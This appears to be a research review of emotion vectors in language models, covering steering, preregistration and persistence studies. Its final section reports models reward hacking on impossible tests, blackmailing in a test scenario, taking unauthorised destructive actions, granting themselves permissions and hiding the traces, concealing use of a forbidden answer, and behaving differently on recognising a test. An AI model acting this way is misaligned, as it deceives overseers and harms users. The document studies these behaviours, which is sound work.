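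Jeong then looked at vectors extracted while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote emotional text. Varying eight choices, such as the number of prompts, the layer, the token position and how the vectors were centred, reduced agreement to 0.02 or 0.03. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, with the other settings matched, reduced it to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Conflicting findings about a model's emotions in two papers may therefore come from their settings rather than the models.

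Close agreement between two models' emotion maps also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Jeong found a correlation of 0.81 between the maps of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, although the two models were at opposite extremes on tests of how readily they yield to a user and follow procedures.

### Appraisals inside a model

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested appraisal theory more directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They used crowd-enVENT, a dataset whose contributors described events and rated each one on 23 appraisals, such as pleasantness or "other-agency" (how much someone else caused the event). The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each rating from a model's activity, which gave them a direction for each appraisal.

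Appraisals tend to occur together, so adding the direction for other-agency might also make an event seem less pleasant. To prevent this, Tak and colleagues removed whatever part of a direction the other appraisals could account for. If $v_a$ is the direction for appraisal *a* and $P_{-a}$ projects a vector onto the space that the other appraisal directions span, the part unique to *a* is

$$z_a = v_a - P_{-a}v_a$$

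They added these unique parts at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, and recorded which emotion it output. Increasing other-agency produced more answers of "anger", and decreasing it produced more answers of "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride". Valence alone is unlikely to explain the shift between anger and guilt, since both are unpleasant. The intervention gave implausible results in early layers and had no effect in late ones.

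This is the best evidence so far that something like appraisal affects how a model identifies emotions, but Tak and colleagues ran the interventions only on the smallest Llama model and studied only texts whose emotion the models had already identified correctly. The prompt asked for an emotion, so some of the activity may reflect the answer the model was about to give. They also describe one result inconsistently. When they increased pleasantness and other-agency together, they report more pride and no joy in the main text, but more joy in a figure caption. Appraisal theory links pride to causing something oneself, so only the caption's version fits the theory well. They also caution that appraisals may merely correlate with emotions in the model.

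The shifts they highlight are among joy, pride, sadness, guilt and anger. A test for fear would need to change certainty and control.

Models may also make little use of an appraisal that researchers can find in their activity. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) asked models what players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would feel. The answers depended mainly on the outcome and its fairness, and hardly at all on accountability, which is close to the blame that is supposed to distinguish anger from other emotions.

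*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared the appraisals of eight models with those of 72 people, using 270 scenarios, 15 emotions and 17 appraisals. The models' answers varied less than people's across scenarios involving the same emotion, and differed more between emotions. The models also agreed with one another more than groups of people did. A single direction for "fear" may therefore suit a model better than it would a person, and Barrett's objection to tidy categories in people might not apply to models.

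However, this study measured only answers, and every question named the emotion, which could encourage stereotyped replies. People saw the same wording, but each human average came from only about four ratings that agreed modestly, so some of the extra variety in the human data is probably noise.

### Predictions locked in July

A researcher who can choose from 171 vectors, dozens of layers and several sets of human ratings can often find some combination that fits a favourite theory. Even an honest replication involves judgment. Hollowell set no numerical threshold in advance for the first study, published in September 2026, so readers have to decide whether its 0.72 is close enough to Anthropic's 0.81.

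Hollowell's study of six Gemma 2 models, published in October 2026, was stricter. On 20 July, Hollowell locked a list of measures and the direction in which each should change with model size or instruction tuning. By then, Hollowell had results for the 27B base model but had not extracted vectors from the other five. For many measures, the plan also set the smallest change that would count. For correlations, this was 0.15, roughly one standard error for the difference between two correlations over 45 emotions.

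| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Larger models have more of their variation on the first component, which tracks valence | The share fell from 31.6% to 26.7% in the base models and from 31.9% to 27.3% in the tuned ones |
| Tuning raises the arousal correlation | It fell at every size, by 0.083 on average, which is below the floor |
| A base model and its tuned version are more alike than two models of different sizes | They were not |
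| Larger models track arousal much better | The correlation rose by 0.17 (base) and 0.22 (tuned), above the floor, but neither rise was statistically significant |
| Arousal leaves the second component if the analysis uses only the 45 rated emotions | It moved to the third component in all six models |

Without the locked plan, Hollowell could have presented the fall in the first component's share as the expected result, and nobody would have known.

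The plan also included a check that showed the arousal trend was fragile. Hollowell's rule was to use the layer nearest two-thirds of the way through each model. In the smallest models, which have 26 layers, that point is 17.33, so the rule selected layer 17. Because this was a close call, Hollowell registered layer 18 as a check. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 but 0.656 at layer 18. Switching to layer 18 shrank the rise between the smallest and largest base models from 0.168 to 0.012, and the rise in the tuned models from 0.215 to 0.119. Both of the smaller rises were below the floor.

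Hollowell didn't decide which comparisons to correct together, or how to run several of the tests, until 25 July, after extracting the vectors but before grading any comparison. The paper labels these later choices separately and lists the registered measures it doesn't report, so readers can discount the results accordingly. The floor for correlations was also higher than necessary, because its calculation didn't account for both correlations using the same 45 emotions. A change below the floor is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

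A preregistered study can still only test the questions it was designed for. Hollowell predicted how the arrangement of emotions would change with size and tuning. No outcome would have favoured the circumplex over appraisal theory, or shown that the "afraid" vector represented fear rather than anger.

### Has anyone compared the theories?

No published study appears to have tested these theories against one another on a model's internal activity, with predictions fixed in advance. The closest is *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), which derived emotion components from a language model and a multimodal model and compared them with human ratings on 34 categories and 14 dimensions. Most components matched categories, but many matched several related ones, as well as dimensions such as valence. One component correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. The paper concludes that this mixture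 of categories and dimensions supports Cowen and Keltner's account. That is a reasonable reading, but many other theories would also predict such a mixture.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for both emotion clusters and valence–arousal axes in models' activity without forcing a choice between them, since a model can have both. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compares how well five categories and two dimensions describe emotion in models, but it uses the models' ratings rather than their activity.

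*A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve text encoders on three theories of emotion, using a different dataset for each. The best encoder explained 68% of the variation in ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, and 54% for the eight emotions in Robert Plutchik's model. Because the words and rating scales also differed, this gap doesn't favour dimensions over categories. A fair comparison would use the same texts for every theory.

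### A short registration for "fear"

To test the name "afraid", researchers need texts for which the theories predict different scores. One way is to write four versions of each premise, all equally unpleasant and agitated. For a man about to give a speech at his sister's wedding, they might be:

- **Danger:** A tent pole cracks, and the canvas sags over the table where his son is sitting. He is too far away to reach him.
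- **Humiliation:** Two hundred guests turn toward him. The pages in his hand are from the wrong speech.
- **Settled anger:** His cousin has told everyone the story he had begged him to keep quiet. He pulls the microphone out of his hand.
- **Open anger:** His cousin has driven off with the gift money, and the police can't say whether they will find him. He snaps his pen in half and waits by the phone.

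The last version matters most. It shares fear's uncertainty and lack of control, but the man is angry.

| What the "afraid" vector encodes | Danger | Humiliation | Settled anger | Open anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal only | High | High | High | High |
| Fear as a single category | High | High | Low | Low |
| Fear as a graded category | High | High | Low | Low, but higher when readers also see some fear |
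| Uncertainty and lack of control | High | High | Low | High |
| One kind of fear, as constructed emotion would allow | High | Low | Low | Low |

The full appraisal theory also includes blame, which is present only in the angry versions, so it predicts the same pattern as an account that treats fear as a single category. Either account would justify the name. A vector for threat would also produce that pattern, and ruling it out requires a different experiment.

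The registration itself could read as follows:

1. The researchers publish the vector and all the code that produced it before anyone writes a test passage. They list every setting that Jeong varied, including numerical precision.
2. The passages follow the same writing rules and reader thresholds as the keyword-free protocol for fear, with all four versions of a premise matched on valence and arousal. The study needs 120 such premises.
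3. The researchers choose the layer at which the model's emotion vectors are least similar to one another on average. This is Jeong's rule, and it uses neither human ratings nor test passages. They standardise the scores against neutral texts at that layer and the two on each side, then average the five. They repeat the analysis leaving out one layer at a time.
4. For each premise, they subtract the open-anger score from the danger score, and separately from the humiliation score. The vector passes if the 95% confidence intervals for both average differences lie entirely above 0.5, whichever layer they leave out. Both differences must also be larger than those from averaged word vectors, which *World Properties without World Models* showed can sort emotion stories well above chance.
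5. If either interval lies entirely below 0.5, the researchers withdraw the name "afraid". If an interval includes 0.5, the result is undecided, and they may run one more study with 120 new premises, which they analyse on their own.

If the true difference is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1, as assumed in the keyword-free protocol, 120 premises give each comparison about a 90% chance of clearing the 0.5 margin. The chance that both clear it is then at least 80%.

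The scores would also help in choosing a replacement name. If open anger scores as high as the two frightening versions while settled anger stays low, the vector probably encodes being powerless and not knowing what will happen. If all four score the same, the name should be no more specific than "agitated and unpleasant". If only the danger version scores high, the vector may encode physical danger, or fear of it, but not fear in general.

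## Testing what the pattern does, whose emotion it tracks and how long it lasts

An "afraid" vector that passed the registered test would be a good measure of fear in text, but the model might never use the direction it points along. To find out, researchers have to change the activity along that direction and see whether the model's behavior changes. Even a clear effect wouldn't show whose fear the vector tracks, or whether the pattern lasts beyond the sentence that triggered it.

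### Readable doesn't mean used

Khan and colleagues scored tweets with the eight emotion directions they had built from Reddit comments, then trained a classifier to tell positive tweets from negative ones using only those scores. It was right 88.7% of the time with activity from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 90.7% with a 3-billion-parameter version. A classifier given the whole activity vector did only slightly better, at 91.7% and 93.5%. These results don't show that Qwen relies on the emotion directions when it labels tweets itself, because the classifier could be picking up information that Qwen's later layers don't use.

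Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction encodes an emotion. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steering toward low arousal raised refusals on one set of prompts from 20% to 86%, and steering toward high arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Nine random directions had no systematic effect. The paper proposes that steering may directly change which words the model writes, which is a simpler explanation than calm making the model cautious. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words like "sure", and a reply that opens with "sorry" usually becomes a refusal.

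*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether steering starts a change that can continue after the steering is removed. The researchers used word tasks rather than emotions. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, but kept everything the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the effect on the answer disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. The same test on an "afraid" vector would show whether the vector starts anything like the reorganisation of processing that Goldenberg and Gross consider necessary for an emotion.

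### Steering what Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from explaining scientific concepts to helping someone stalk an ex-partner, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

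There were some odd exceptions. The model's favourite activity, openly admitting uncertainty (2885), scored only 0.004 for "blissful". Working on something the model finds boring (1159) scored 0.023, higher than most of the activities it liked.

For the causal test, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and steered only on the words describing one group. They tested 35 emotion vectors this way, each at a strength of 0.5. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that leads by 212 points wins 77% of the time, and one that trails by 303 wins 15%. Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated 0.85 with how well the vector's score had tracked preference before steering.

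That is good evidence that the vectors carry something the model uses when it chooses. The layer results also show why reading a vector isn't enough to establish this. The "blissful" and "hostile" scores tracked preference about equally well at every layer tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that those are the layers where the model reads the options to compare them.

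However, at the same strength of 0.5, "blissful" made the model stop mentioning the fraud it was describing. The model may therefore have preferred some steered activities because it had lost track of what they were.

### Would valence alone give the same result?

Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude rate the valence of each emotion word. These ratings correlated 0.76 with how well the vectors tracked preference, so valence accounts for about 58% (0.76²) of the variation in tracking. The researchers conclude that the link between emotion vectors and preference largely reflects valence.

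Valence might also explain the 0.85. If rated valence were the only thing connecting how well a vector tracks preference with how much it changes preference, then

$$r_{\text{tracking, steering}} = r_{\text{tracking, valence}} \times r_{\text{valence, steering}} \le 0.76$$

The observed correlation of 0.85 is higher, which hints that the vectors share something beyond valence. This is only a hint because the researchers chose the 35 vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. A word's rating is also only a rough measure of how much valence its vector carries.

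In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) took a more direct approach and steered seven open models with a vector for valence itself. The vector was the difference between a model's average activity on passages about four pleasant states and its average activity on passages about four unpleasant ones. Each model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote about its experience there. They steered the model during visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would continue in. In most of the models, more positive steering made the steered zone more attractive. A vector for valence can therefore change preferences without representing any particular emotion.

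Berg and Kaiser also show that a model can have a valence direction long before it uses that direction. The developers of OLMo-2-32B released versions from several stages of training, and the valence vectors from every stage pointed in nearly the same direction. But the model's choices depended on hidden valence mainly after a late training stage that used pairs of better and worse answers.

Other models may have different preferences from Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, emotion scores on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22.

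The preference experiment supports calling the "blissful" vector pleasant and the "hostile" vector unpleasant. Justifying the specific names would require showing that vectors with similar valence affect preferences for different activities. For example, "hostile" should make helping someone less attractive than "miserable" does, even if both lower the average score by the same amount.

### Removing the emotion directions

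Steering shows what happens when a model has more of a pattern than usual. To find out whether it normally needs the pattern, researchers can remove it. Khan and colleagues did this while Qwen labelled 600 tweets as positive or negative. Each of their eight directions is a difference from the average of the others, so the eight sum to zero and span only seven dimensions. If the columns of *Q* are seven perpendicular directions of length one that span this subspace, the intervention replaces each token's activity *h* with

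$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h$$

Setting β = 1 removes everything in the emotion subspace. Accuracy fell by more than nine points in both models, compared with less than one point when the researchers removed random seven-dimensional subspaces.

Removing a random subspace isn't a fair comparison, because a model's activity is concentrated in some directions and a random subspace mostly misses them. Measured by squared length, removing the emotion subspace changed 4.66% of the activity in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, while removing a random subspace changed only 0.77% and 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced β for each tweet until the two changes were equally large.

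| Accuracy on 600 tweets | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Whole emotion subspace removed | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Random subspaces removed (average of 50) | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Emotion subspace partly removed, to match the random change | 84.0% | 85.9% |

When the changes were equal in size, removing emotion directions lowered the two models' scores by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random ones did, or about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for running eight comparisons, though a stricter interval for the larger model included zero. On a second dataset, of sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. The researchers call the results exploratory because they had looked at the tweets before settling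 on this analysis.

The matched comparison left most of the emotion subspace in place. The squared size of the change grows with β², so matching the random change requires a β of roughly √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) = 0.21 in the larger. The small matched effects therefore don't mean that Qwen makes little use of these directions.

Khan and colleagues also found that 57% to 59% of a sentiment direction trained on labelled tweets lies inside the emotion subspace, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces. Removing emotion directions therefore removes much of the difference between positive and negative, which the model needs for the task. The researchers say their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. To look for one, they could remove an equally large part of the subspace that separates anger from fear, leave valence intact, and test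 whether the model starts confusing anger with fear.

### The controls an intervention needs

Each kind of comparison rules out a different explanation for an effect.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance would change the behaviour |
| Equal-sized changes | The emotion vector simply changed the activity more |
| Emotions with the same valence and arousal | Anything unpleasant and agitated would do it |
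| Non-emotion traits and concepts | The behaviour depends on something like caution, which several vectors can produce |

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) used an unusually wide range of controls. It switched off units that respond to fear in a model that reads both images and text, which changed the model's judgments of hazards by 0.129 on the study's scale. The researchers also tried switching off random units, units from the same layers, equally active non-emotion units, and units selected after shuffling the emotion labels. None of these produced effects much above 0.05. The shuffled-label control is especially useful because searching through enough units will always turn up some that look important by chance.

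The study also found that a positive emotion direction of the same size didn't reproduce the effect, and concluded that the effect isn't a general result of emotion. But the effect could still come from unpleasantness, and a comparison with anger or disgust directions would test that better.

Changes of equal size can also damage the text by different amounts. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* steered model outputs along a line from joy to anger, and three blinded raters agreed that the tone had changed as intended. But steering toward joy left the text fluent, while steering toward anger produced garbled profanity. Researchers should therefore match vectors on how coherent the output remains, as well as on length. The same precautions are needed when copying activity from another text, as Keeman did.

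Controls for non-emotion traits can change what a result means. Peiris notes that in Mythos Preview, negative emotion vectors such as "paranoid" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, but so did vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist". Caution could explain both effects. Berg and Kaiser built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and these shifted choices less than the valence vector did. Some of them shifted the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests that the model avoided any zone associated with steering. Testing each vector in both directions is an easy way to detect this.

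Gambling would be a good test for "afraid", since *Sparks of Rationality* found that prompting models with fear makes them avoid gambling and prompting them with anger does the opposite. If steering with "afraid" and "angry" at equal strength also has these opposite effects, the unpleasantness and arousal that the two emotions share can't explain them. Researchers could also remove valence and arousal from the vector before steering, the way Tak and colleagues isolated each appraisal. They should add the remainder at the length it has inside the original vector, because stretching it to full length could make a trivial remainder look powerful. If the remainder still makes the model avoid gambles, it carries something more specific than general distress, though a vector for danger might pass too.

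### Whose emotion is it?

If a user says their boss fired them without warning after fifteen years, a high "sad" score could reflect the user's feelings or the tone of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ, including one from a user who isn't worried about sharp chest pains. Scores at the end of the message correlated only 0.11 with scores at the colon before the reply. Scores at the colon also predicted scores on the reply better than scores from the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59).

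The vectors seem to track the emotion of whoever is speaking. To examine this, the researchers generated dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. For each party's turns, they computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

The current-speaker vectors were nearly the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and the same was true of the other-speaker vectors. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion, such as "I am afraid" and "the other speaker is afraid", were almost at right angles. Replacing the human and the assistant with two ordinary characters gave very similar vectors. The original story vectors mostly resembled the current-speaker set.

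Steering confirmed the difference. When the user had only greeted Claude, the current-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a reply that begged for help, while the other-speaker vector produced a reply that reassured the user they were safe. Other-speaker vectors may represent a reaction to the other speaker's emotion as well as a perception of it, since the one for "angry" is closest to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

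The model also represents which named person feels which emotion. In each of 16 short texts, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both again. When the text returned to a calm friend, even just as "her", the "calm" score rose in the later layers while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. A vector that measured only the passage's general mood would not change with the person mentioned.

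Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one of 15 emotions but displayed another. When users criticised the AI and it answered calmly, the "angry" vector from these dialogues was active during the reply, although the ordinary "angry" vector was not. This does not necessarily show that the Assistant had a real emotion behind its polite reply.

Steering suggested that this pattern represents the denial of anger rather than suppressed anger. In one test, David owes money to a man who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, he admits that he is afraid. With the hidden-fear vector, he insists that he isn't afraid of anything. The researchers concluded that such vectors represent the denial of an emotion one would expect in the situation, and named them "emotion deflection" vectors. They are further evidence that the model understands what people conceal,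 but not that it is concealing anything itself.

Berg and Kaiser tested whose valence the pattern tracks. They rewrote the zone visits so that someone called Maya went instead of the model, and steered only on the passages about her visits. This shifted the model's own choice of zone about as much as when the model had made the visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. When the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation, each one's visits had somewhat more influence on that visitor's choice. But steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Steering seems to have made the model treat the zone as good or bad for anyone, not just for the visitor.

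### The search for a lasting state

Someone who gets terrible news is usually still sad a minute later, even while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting signal, one that shows a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it matters to the current sentence. In this search, they built the hidden-emotion classifier that failed on ordinary documents. Its training dialogues began by describing how a character felt, and hiding the emotion was only one of five things the character might then do.

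| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The neutral-topic row matters most because the emotion is least likely to show in the words there. Accuracy was lowest in that row, though still well above the 7% expected from guessing. Even that accuracy may reflect quirks of the generated dialogues, since the passages the classifier scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content. The results don't rule out a lasting state, since the model might store one in a way that a linear classifier can't read, or in the information that later tokens retrieve through attention.

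At each token *t*, an attention head adds up information from that token and the earlier ones:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, \text{value}_s$$

The weight $a_{t,s}$ is how much the head draws on token *s*. It can be close to zero for a thousand tokens after a frightening sentence and then rise when the fear becomes relevant. A probe on the tokens in between would find no sign of the fear, although the model could still retrieve that information from the earlier tokens. Models usually store these values and the keys used to compute the weights in the KV cache.

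Berg and Kaiser tested whether this store can carry valence. A model first wrote all its descriptions of the zones without steering. The researchers then had it process the finished text again, steering only during the turns about one zone. All the words were identical in every condition, and the steering was off when the model chose. They measured its preference as

$$m = \log p(\text{steered zone}) - \log p(\text{other zone})$$

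and compared *m* with its value when the model processed the same text without any steering. In five of the seven models, positive steering raised *m* and negative steering lowered it, in proportion to the dose. Most models could still repeat the first passage accurately, so the steering had not simply scrambled their record of the text.

This result partly answers a question from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), which found that brief steering, sometimes at a single token, often has much of the effect of continuous steering. The question is whether the effect persists through a hidden internal change or through the words the model writes while steered. Berg and Kaiser found both for valence. They also cite a 2026 study in which Sauers and colleagues detected emotion-related traces hundreds of tokens after brief steering.

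However, these traces came from artificial steering, and Berg and Kaiser tested pleasantness, not fear. They also gave OLMo a tool for clearing the steering, which it used on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% under random steering. This resembles an animal escaping something unpleasant, but the steering was still active when OLMo generated its response, so the vector may have directly raised the probability of words like "reset".

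### Does an emotion have to last?

Adolphs and Anderson use persistence as one of the features for recognising emotional states, and Goldenberg and Gross also look for sustained changes. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that this requirement may not suit transformers. A brain has to keep a state active to use it later, whereas a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens. An apparently consistent mood might be the same emotion concept reactivated repeatedly.

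*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model keeps no state between calls. A chat service sends the model the earlier conversation with each call, and the model processes the text as if for the first time. If the conversation is intact, the model can rebuild the same activity from it. An emotion that returns whenever the model rereads its cause could influence a whole conversation without being continuously present.

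But looking up information about an emotion is different from being in an emotional state. A person can remember being frightened yesterday without being frightened now. That memory will mostly affect decisions to which it is relevant, while fear that is still present can affect decisions unrelated to its cause. An emotional state in a model should also be able to affect unrelated decisions, whatever mechanism sustains it.

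*SCoPE* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in conversations, summarises psychological research showing that human emotions carry over from one moment to the next and then fade toward a baseline, at rates that vary with the person and the situation. Anthropic used its classifier to look for a signal at every token, which is therefore a stricter requirement than people would meet. A fairer test would be whether the effect outlasts its trigger and then declines.

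One could test whether a threat has a lasting effect by threatening the Assistant, giving it several pages of unrelated work, and then offering it a gamble. If the threat makes it more cautious than an equally unpleasant insult does, the effect has lasted. Researchers could then block attention from the later tokens to the threat. If the caution disappears, the model had been attending back to the threat. If they block attention to the threat only from the tokens where the model makes its choice, and the caution remains, the tokens in between had been carrying the effect forward.

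### From the concept of fear to the model's fear

People use one concept of fear for a neighbour, a character in a novel and themselves. Anthropic's vectors are similar, because they apply to any speaker, follow named people, and change how the model describes a stranger. These findings support the name "concept of fear" to the extent that the vector also distinguishes fear from anger and danger. The failed search for a lasting state doesn't count against that name, because a concept doesn't have to stay active.

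"The model's fear" is a different claim, and it could refer to the model itself or to the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to one of its characters. Fear that appears only while the model writes as the Assistant could belong to that character. If the model itself were afraid, a threat should still affect it when it next writes dialogue for a cheerful character. The claim would also require each of the following findings. Together they would support a claim about a functional state, but they would not show that the model feels anything.

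| Finding needed for "the model's fear" | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to the model have an effect that threats to others lack | Direct the same threat at the Assistant, the user and a fictional character, in matched wording | Anthropic found no emotion vectors specific to the Assistant |
| The effect outlasts the threat and reaches unrelated choices | Insert neutral work between the threat and a gamble | Artificial steering left a trace of valence in five open models |
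| The state affects the model's own choices more than its predictions about others | Repeat the Maya experiment with an "afraid" vector | For valence, Maya's visits counted about as much as the model's, except when both appeared in one conversation |
| The lasting effect is specific to fear | Compare it with the effects of equally strong anger and disgust | Berg and Kaiser's vector combined several unpleasant states, so it can't separate them |

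## Separating desperation from the situation that provokes it

Anthropic's "desperate" vector affects serious misbehaviour, and Peiris has proposed a specific alternative account of what it encodes. People usually become desperate when they have a lot to lose and few options left. A vector whose activation rises in such situations could encode the desperation, the shortage of options, or both.

### Failed tests, deadlines and pleas

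Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the vector's score in tests where Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaves. In one, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one of the checks requires a speed that a legitimate solution can't reach. The score stayed low while the model read the task, then rose after the first failure and kept rising with later ones. It was high when the model settled on a shortcut that would pass the checks without working for every list, a kind of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. The score fell once the shortcut had passed.

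In the blackmail test, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. The desperation score jumped on an email in which the executive, openly distressed, begs a colleague to keep the secret. It climbed again on a passage that contains only a deadline, the news that the restrictions would start in less than two hours. In an ordinary programming session, the score also rose when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. These transcripts can't show whether distress or scarcity affects the vector more, because it seems to respond to both.

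Steering with "desperate" and "calm" had large and opposite effects. The figures below are for a strength of 0.05.

| | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With "calm", cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. The blackmail rates come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone. These rates also leave out some misbehaviour, such as telling the whole company about the affair, which the model often did when the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength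 of 0.1.

More cheating did not always come with visible desperation. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector in the list task, the model's prose stayed composed while it cheated. When they subtracted "calm" instead, the model wrote in capitals and called what it was doing cheating. But in the blackmail test, adding "desperate" made the model's reasoning frantic. The evidence for hidden desperation comes from the programming tasks and doesn't apply to everything the vector does.

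### Three kinds of episode in Claude Mythos Preview

Later in April 2026, Anthropic applied emotion vectors to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The results, published in the model's system card (a report on its abilities and risks), differ between kinds of misbehaviour.

In one of the episodes involving repeated failure, the model tried to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" score climbed during the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. The model reworked that idea 56 times, and the score spiked when the model briefly doubted the idea would succeed. Near the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

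In another transcript, a tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" score peaked early, the "desperate" score built up gradually, and the "sorry" score rose while the model drafted its apology. The model also wrote the word "desperate" in code comments, which could have raised the score for that word.

Other episodes involved destructive actions that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files. Anthropic cut off real programming sessions just before such an action and had the model continue from that point many times. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Without steering, too, positive emotion vectors were on average more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive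 action than before the model stopped to think in a similar session. Anthropic suggests that the negative vectors encourage something like the rumination of a person in a low mood.

In two further sessions, an early version of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. In one, it gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and removed the traces. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, used that answer, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic examined these sessions with SAE features and an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Verbalisers can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to themes that recur across many tokens.

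Peiris pointed out that Anthropic had not reported both emotion vectors and SAE features for every kind of episode:

| Episodes | Emotion vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure | "Desperate" rises, then falls when the model finds a way forward | Not reported |
| Destructive actions | Positive emotions higher beforehand, negative ones lower | Features for unsafe code and rule-breaking active |
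| Concealment | Not reported | Features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion active |

### "Few options left"

According to the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how many actions remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotion stories will partly capture these features. On Peiris's account, the "desperate" vector tracks an agent running out of options and only correlates with desperation.

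Such a correlation could be high. Suppose that, across ordinary stories, readers' ratings of how desperate a character is correlate 0.8 with their ratings of how few options the character has. A vector that perfectly measured the lack of options, and nothing else, would also correlate 0.8 with the desperation ratings.

Peiris mainly argues that the situational hypothesis explains all three kinds of episode with one mechanism, in which the model continues in whatever way suits its situation. An agent with no way forward takes extreme measures, a competent agent with a clear path presses on, and an agent with a known violation to hide conceals it. The emotion reading needs a separate explanation for each, because negative emotion comes before cheating but positive emotion comes before destruction.

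This is a good argument against treating negative emotion in general as the cause of misbehaviour, although experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had already shown that valence wasn't enough, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The argument is weaker against the name "desperate", because the negative emotions that Anthropic names in the destructive-action experiment are frustration and paranoia, and different unpleasant emotions can have different effects. Goldenberg and Gross note that anger motivates people to confront things, while guilt motivates them to make amends.

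Peiris's most interesting evidence is the incorrect proof, where the "satisfied" score rose even though the model had achieved nothing. Peiris argues that the score reflected the change in context from being stuck to presenting finished work, not real success.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more desperation should have made the model look desperate. Peiris overlooks the blackmail transcripts, in which the model did sound frantic. Peiris later misdescribes the cheating experiment as a case where steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. Steering toward "desperate" greatly increased cheating and left the tone composed.

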